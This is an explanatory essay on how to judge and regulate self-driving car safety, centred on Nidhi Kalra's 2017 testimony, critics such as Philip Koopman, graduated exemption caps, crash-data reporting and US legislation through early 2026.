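Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for more than 25 years, objects to using the average driver as a benchmark. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told a House subcommittee that the usual figure of one death per 100 million miles includes drunk and distracted drivers, people without seat belts, and cars too old to have modern safety features.

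Kalra's House statements put alcohol's share of fatal crashes at 29 percent. If drunk drivers account for few of the miles driven, sober drivers' fatal crash rate is nearly 29 percent below average, and a car 10 percent safer than average would be about a quarter more dangerous than a sober driver. Kalra could reply that autonomous vehicles would replace drunk drivers too, so the average is the right benchmark for total deaths. That is true if the cars replace a typical mix of drivers, but not if the first buyers are mostly careful people who would otherwise have driven a new car with good brakes.

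A car's death rate depends on the roads it uses as well as how it is driven. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its turnpike, so a car that stayed on the turnpike could easily beat the state average without driving well. They also describe a "risk subsidy," in which a car with automatic emergency braking is safer than an older fleet even though its self-driving software makes it somewhat more dangerous than it would be with the braking alone.

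Their other main objection concerns who gets hurt. They quote a researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer vehicle occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which the public might reject despite the net 900 lives saved. Koopman proposed three conditions in his testimony for removing the safety driver: the car should conform to the industry's own safety standards, not shift risk onto vulnerable people, and not drive in ways that would be negligent in a human. Comparisons with human crash rates would come once there were enough data.

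Koopman and Widen say *The Enemy of Good* argues that any measurable reduction in deaths is a reason to deploy the cars. That is a fair reading of the press release but a less fair one of Kalra, who had used the example of the airbag to make much the same point about vulnerable people as they do. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, companies, critics and regulators still measure the cars against different standards.

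### Does early use speed up learning?

Koopman also doubted that experience would reliably make the cars safe. He told Congress that their software is good at what it has been taught and bad at surprises, and that nobody knew whether developers could teach it enough. If he was right, cars that started out 10 percent safer might not get much better. In the simplified formula, they would save about 3,000 lives a year instead of 26,600 when driving 80 percent of miles. Introducing the cars early would still be worthwhile, but the gain would be much smaller than publicized.

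The case is also weaker if developers can improve the cars a great deal without selling them widely, through test fleets, simulation or the shadow mode that Kalra had praised. Waymo achieved its record in far fewer miles than widespread use would bring, although it did carry paying passengers on public roads. If cars in the late-introduction scenario became nearly perfect by 2035 and went on sale then, the harm from waiting would fall by about a third, by the same straight-line calculation.

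These doubts most weaken the case for allowing cars that are still worse than human drivers, an option Kalra raised but did not endorse. Cars that were 10 percent more dangerous and drove 1 percent of miles would cause about 37 extra deaths a year, while reaching the final state one year sooner would save more than 26,000 lives. But the deaths would come first, and the later benefit might never come. Koopman and Widen call it ethically controversial to expose today's road users to more risk for the sake of tomorrow's, and argue that any such calculation should discount the future benefit to account for that uncertainty. In a discussion at Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, one contributor compared the argument that delay causes deaths to objecting to a trial of a new cancer drug because people will die of cancer while it runs.

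On his blog, Safe Autonomy (2023), Koopman questions whether autonomous vehicles are the best way to save those lives. He wrote that better emergency braking, safer public transit and action against drunk and distracted driving could reduce deaths sooner and for less money. Even a perfect robotaxi would take many years to have a large effect, he argued, because the average American car is about 12 years old.

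## What rules and what data did Kalra ask for?

Kalra asked Congress for rules that could work before anyone knew how safe the cars were or agreed on how safe they should be. In February 2017, she recommended that practical safety tests be developed quickly and built into a federal framework that would allow more cars on the road as they met stricter criteria. In the meantime, she wanted companies to run limited pilot studies and share data.

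Companies, academics or regulators could devise the tests, but Kalra wanted someone independent to validate them. Parts of the industry were wary of outside checks. At the February hearing, Anders Karrberg of Volvo objected to third-party certification and said that the existing system, in which manufacturers certify their own cars, had worked for 30 years. Kalra was asking for less than third-party certification, because a company could still run a validated test on its own cars.

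### Stricter tests for wider use

Carmakers normally test a new technology in simulations, laboratories and limited road trials, and may then quickly put it into millions of vehicles. After that they collect little data beyond crash reports and customer feedback, and most improvements arrive only in new cars. Kalra thought this process was wrong for autonomous vehicles, because testing before sale could not show whether they were safe enough, and because developers would keep improving the software afterward by updating the whole fleet.

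Kalra proposed a lower safety threshold for early demonstration projects in controlled surroundings and a higher one for consumer use everywhere. A hundred cars on quiet roads do little total harm, even if they drive somewhat worse than humans. She did not put a number on either threshold, but said that choosing them would take value judgments as well as evidence, such as research on the risks people tolerate elsewhere.

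Pilot studies would apply the same reasoning before the framework existed. Operators could make crashes rarer by driving only on simple, well-maintained routes in good weather, and by teaching local people how to behave around the cars. They could make crashes less harmful by limiting speed and ensuring that passengers wore seat belts. Gene Green of Texas asked what restrictions Kalra had in mind, and she answered that companies might adopt them voluntarily or regulators might later impose them. But a pilot study's results apply only to the conditions it covers, so a good record on dry suburban streets is little evidence of how the cars would perform in snow.

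Kalra's main model was the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. A drug goes through animal tests, human trials and monitoring after it goes on sale, and it must meet stricter requirements as more people take it. Kalra acknowledged complaints that the process is slow and expensive, but said few people would want drugs on the market without any evaluation.

The comparison with drug trials supports gradual exposure but is imperfect. Pedestrians near a test car have not agreed to take part, as trial volunteers have. A car's software also changes from one phase to the next, unlike a drug. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra acknowledged that an update can make a car worse, and that regulators would need a statistical method for combining data from before and after the update.

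Her other example was early aviation. Commercial flights in the 1920s had one death per 13,500 miles flown, while the government's Air Mail Service, which had a strict safety program for pilots, aircraft and flights, had one per 789,000. Its record was one reason the airlines asked for regulation, which began in 1926. In 2014, US airlines flew more than 7.6 billion miles without a death. But the Air Mail Service was a government operation, so its record is better evidence that strict safety rules work than that the government can impose them on private companies. Kalra concluded only that effective regulation was possible and would take many revisions.

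### State rules and Level 3 cars

The companies' main complaint in February was about state laws. Joseph Okpaku of Lyft said more than 20 states had introduced nearly 60 bills since the start of the year, and Karrberg wanted NHTSA to ask the states explicitly not to regulate the cars. Kalra also disliked a patchwork of rules and thought a safety framework required extensive resources and expertise, but she did not ask the states to refrain from regulating the cars. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, she told Doris Matsui of California that the states had to balance the competing needs until federal rules existed, and that the federal government should help them avoid contradictory laws.

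Several states had already begun to set graduated requirements. Many let companies test without demonstrating safety if a trained driver sat behind the wheel, and set stricter conditions for tests without one. Pennsylvania's draft policy required a company to show that its system could fully control the vehicle in all driving conditions, a requirement Kalra compared to a road test.

Kalra was reluctant to ban Level 3 cars, which need a person ready to take over. That fits her graded approach, under which regulators could have allowed a small number and watched their crash rates.

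### The exemption cap

In February, Kalra answered "maybe" to allowing more exemptions, partly because she saw no sign that anyone would reach the existing limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra later counted only eight requests since 1994 for exemptions to develop or evaluate new safety features, and half of them concerned motorcycles.

In May, Kalra proposed two stages instead of an immediate rise to 100,000, with the second to begin only after the first cars had proved safe. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra calculated that if half of the 36 companies registered to test in California each sold 100,000 exempt cars, those cars would make up almost 1 percent of US passenger vehicles within a year.

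By the summer, Kalra doubted that exemptions were the right tool at all. Exemptions normally depend on whether a person can drive an unusual vehicle as safely as a standard one. In 2004, for example, NHTSA let three manufacturers sell motorcycles with the rear brake on the left handlebar instead of a foot pedal, after they provided evidence that the design was at least as safe. Regulators need to know whether an autonomous car can drive itself safely, and the FMVSS do not cover that. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra imagined a car that met every standard but drove into the nearest wall. Its maker could sell it without an exemption, although NHTSA would soon take it off the road.

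The cap also doesn't limit robotaxis that keep their steering wheels and pedals and meet the FMVSS, as Waymo's do. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra therefore proposed a separate federal system for all cars that can drive themselves without supervision, whether or not they comply.

### Trading risk for information

Kalra explained the reasoning behind this system in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles Amid Uncertainty*, a talk at the Automated Vehicles Symposium in San Francisco. The proceedings, AUVSI's *Automated Vehicles Symposium 2017* (2017), list the talk and give the event's dates as July 11–13, 2017. The slides' file name suggests that she spoke on Tuesday morning, July 11.

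Kalra argued that when regulators allow more self-driving cars, they learn more about how safe the cars are but put more people at risk. She illustrated this with the chart from *Driving to Safety*, which plots the miles needed to detect a difference between autonomous and human drivers. A line marks 60 million miles on one slide and 240 million on another. Only differences that fall below the line can be detected within that many miles.

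The two marks are distances, not numbers of deaths or injuries. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra explained that a privately owned car covers about 12,000 miles a year, so 5,000 cars would drive 60 million miles in their first year and 20,000 cars would drive 240 million. They estimated what regulators could learn from each fleet:

| | 5,000 cars | 20,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in the first year | 60 million | 240 million |
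| Deaths expected at the 2015 human rate | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Detectable difference in crashes | 10 percent | Almost any |
| Detectable difference in injuries | 15 percent | Almost any |
| Detectable difference in deaths | Only an extreme one | Above 55 percent |

These estimates are too optimistic if regulators count only reported events. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 60 million miles gives a 50 percent chance of detecting a reduction of about 14 percent in reported crashes or 21 percent in reported injuries. The estimate for deaths is wrong at the usual 95 percent confidence level, since the cars would have to drive 275 million miles even if no one died. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra offered the numbers as illustrations, not recommendations, but a regulator who relied on them would raise the cap too soon.

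The argument for starting small holds even if those numbers are wrong. If the cars turned out to be twice as deadly as human drivers, a fleet of 5,000 would cause about 1.3 deaths a year instead of 0.7, while a fleet of 100,000 would cause about 27 instead of 13. NHTSA could also recall a small fleet more easily. Kalra compared a single large increase in the cap to closing the barn door after the horse has bolted, and the graduated approach to having several barn doors.

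To enter the first stage, a company would submit evidence such as supervised driving in varied conditions, track tests, simulations or results from shadow mode. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra admitted that this evidence would not be enough to measure safety, so the first few thousand cars would still be on the road before they were proven safe. If they performed well, the cap would rise in steps, perhaps to 50,000 and then 100,000, and eventually disappear. Other researchers had proposed similar schemes, including Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan, who wrote about graduated licensing for self-driving cars in 2015.

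For robotaxis, Fraade-Blanar and Kalra preferred to limit miles driven rather than the number of vehicles. Waymo's experience supports that choice, since its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, about as much as 17,000 privately owned cars.

### Sharing data with competitors and regulators

Kalra wanted developers to share driving data so that each company's cars could learn from the whole industry's experience. In February she cited aviation as an industry where sharing had quickly improved safety. She acknowledged serious concerns about trade secrets but thought companies could address them. In a footnote she added that developers' designs differed greatly, which might limit what one could learn from another's data. She did not explain how to persuade a company with far more data than its rivals to share it with them.

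She also wanted companies to report regularly to policymakers on miles driven, crashes and failures. Such reports would give early evidence of safety problems and reveal less about a company's technology than raw driving data would. But they can create bad incentives if regulators choose the wrong measure.

Pratt criticized California's disengagement reports for rewarding easy testing. Suppose a car disengages once every 500 miles downtown and once every 5,000 miles in the suburbs. A company that divides its miles equally between them will report a disengagement about every 900 miles. If it drives 90 percent of its miles in the suburbs, the figure improves to about 2,600 miles without any change in the car.

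Ableson offered General Motors as a counterexample, saying it tested in a very difficult environment and published its data anyway. One company's example does not remove the incentive. Kalra had her own doubts about miles between interventions, but later in 2017 she and Fraade-Blanar still counted it as useful supporting evidence, while noting that human drivers have no comparable measure. Crash rates are harder to manipulate, but they also depend on where a car drives, so companies would need to report road and weather conditions too.

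### Tesla's 40 percent

Kalra's best example of inadequate data came from NHTSA. In January 2017 the agency closed an investigation into a fatal May 2016 crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. (Kalra's written testimony gives the year of the crash as 2015.) NHTSA reported that Teslas with Autopilot had 40 percent fewer crashes in which airbags deployed than Teslas from before its introduction.

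Kalra objected that NHTSA had published neither the miles driven by each group nor the statistical significance of the difference. Without them, readers could not tell whether the reduction was real. If two groups of cars had driven the same distance, a 40 percent reduction from 10 crashes to 6 could easily be luck, but a reduction from 100 to 60 would be very unlikely to be. Kalra noted that Autopilot had driven many millions of miles, so the difference might well be significant.

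Her caution proved justified. Quality Control Systems, a Maryland research firm, sued for the data and published its analysis in 2019. It found that mileage records were missing or incomplete for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the rate of airbag crashes was 59 percent higher after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering component of Autopilot. These cars were a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of the total, so the result does not prove that Autosteer caused crashes, but it left NHTSA's figure without reliable support.

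### Law and regulation since 2017

Congress came close to raising the exemption cap in 2017. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Self-Driving Vehicle Legislation* (2018) lists 14 draft bills before a June 2017 hearing. One was the Practical Automated Vehicle Exemptions (PAVE) Act. Two weeks after the hearing, in San Francisco, Kalra criticized the act's proposed cap of 100,000. Another draft bill concerned sharing vehicle records for safety.

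On September 6, the House passed a broader bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, by voice vote. The Congressional Research Service (2017) reported that the bill would expand exemptions, prevent states from setting their own design rules, and require manufacturers to submit a "safety assessment certification." The cap on exemptions would rise to 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third.

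The phased caps resembled Kalra's proposal, but they would rise as time passed, while she wanted them to rise only after the cars had proved safe. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra called the certification a useful starting point and suggested clearer requirements for evidence, possibly with independent certification. The proposals they discussed already included a gradual increase from 25,000, so the similarity is not evidence that Kalra influenced the bill, which the Senate never passed.

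NHTSA used its existing powers instead. In February 2020 it gave its first exemption for an autonomous vehicle to Nuro, a company Kalra's spouse had co-founded. Nuro could deploy up to 5,000 small delivery vehicles over two years. They carried no people and had a top speed of 25 miles per hour, restrictions much like those Kalra had recommended for pilot studies. Nuro applied under a provision for low-emission vehicles, which requires only that an exemption not unreasonably lower safety. It therefore didn't have to prove that its vehicle was as safe as a standard one, a problem Kalra had raised in February 2017.

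In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, which met part of Kalra's request for data. But the order does not require companies to report all the miles they drive, so its data alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. In 2025, NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and excluding some minor ones. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Looking Under the Hood* (2025), Kevin Mullin of California criticized the reduced reporting and NHTSA's staff cuts. He said he and his colleagues had been asking the agency for years, including under the previous administration, to collect more information about autonomous vehicles.

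Congress was still discussing a federal framework in early 2026. House members considered new legislation in January, and a Senate committee held a hearing on February 4. *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, from the Eno Center for Transportation, a research group, summarizes the hearing. Jeff Farrah, who heads the industry's trade association, asked for a national repository of safety data and a requirement that companies submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that their vehicles are safe. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said companies should keep safety cases up to date instead of treating them as a one-time checklist.

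Both ideas are close to what Kalra wanted, though the Eno Center's account does not mention her. They would need a capable regulator, and Senator Maria Cantwell said NHTSA had lost 25 percent of its employees in the past year. Senator Gary Peters was concerned about a regulatory gap for Level 3 cars. Kalra had answered a question about Level 3 cars in the House nine years earlier.

States have kept much of the control over where the cars drive. In California, companies need state permits to run cars without a driver. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, after a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The department also said that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. Kalra had wanted regulators to expand the cars'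 operating conditions as evidence of safety accumulated. California applied the same principle in reverse by acting after a single serious crash, without waiting for enough miles to calculate a crash rate.
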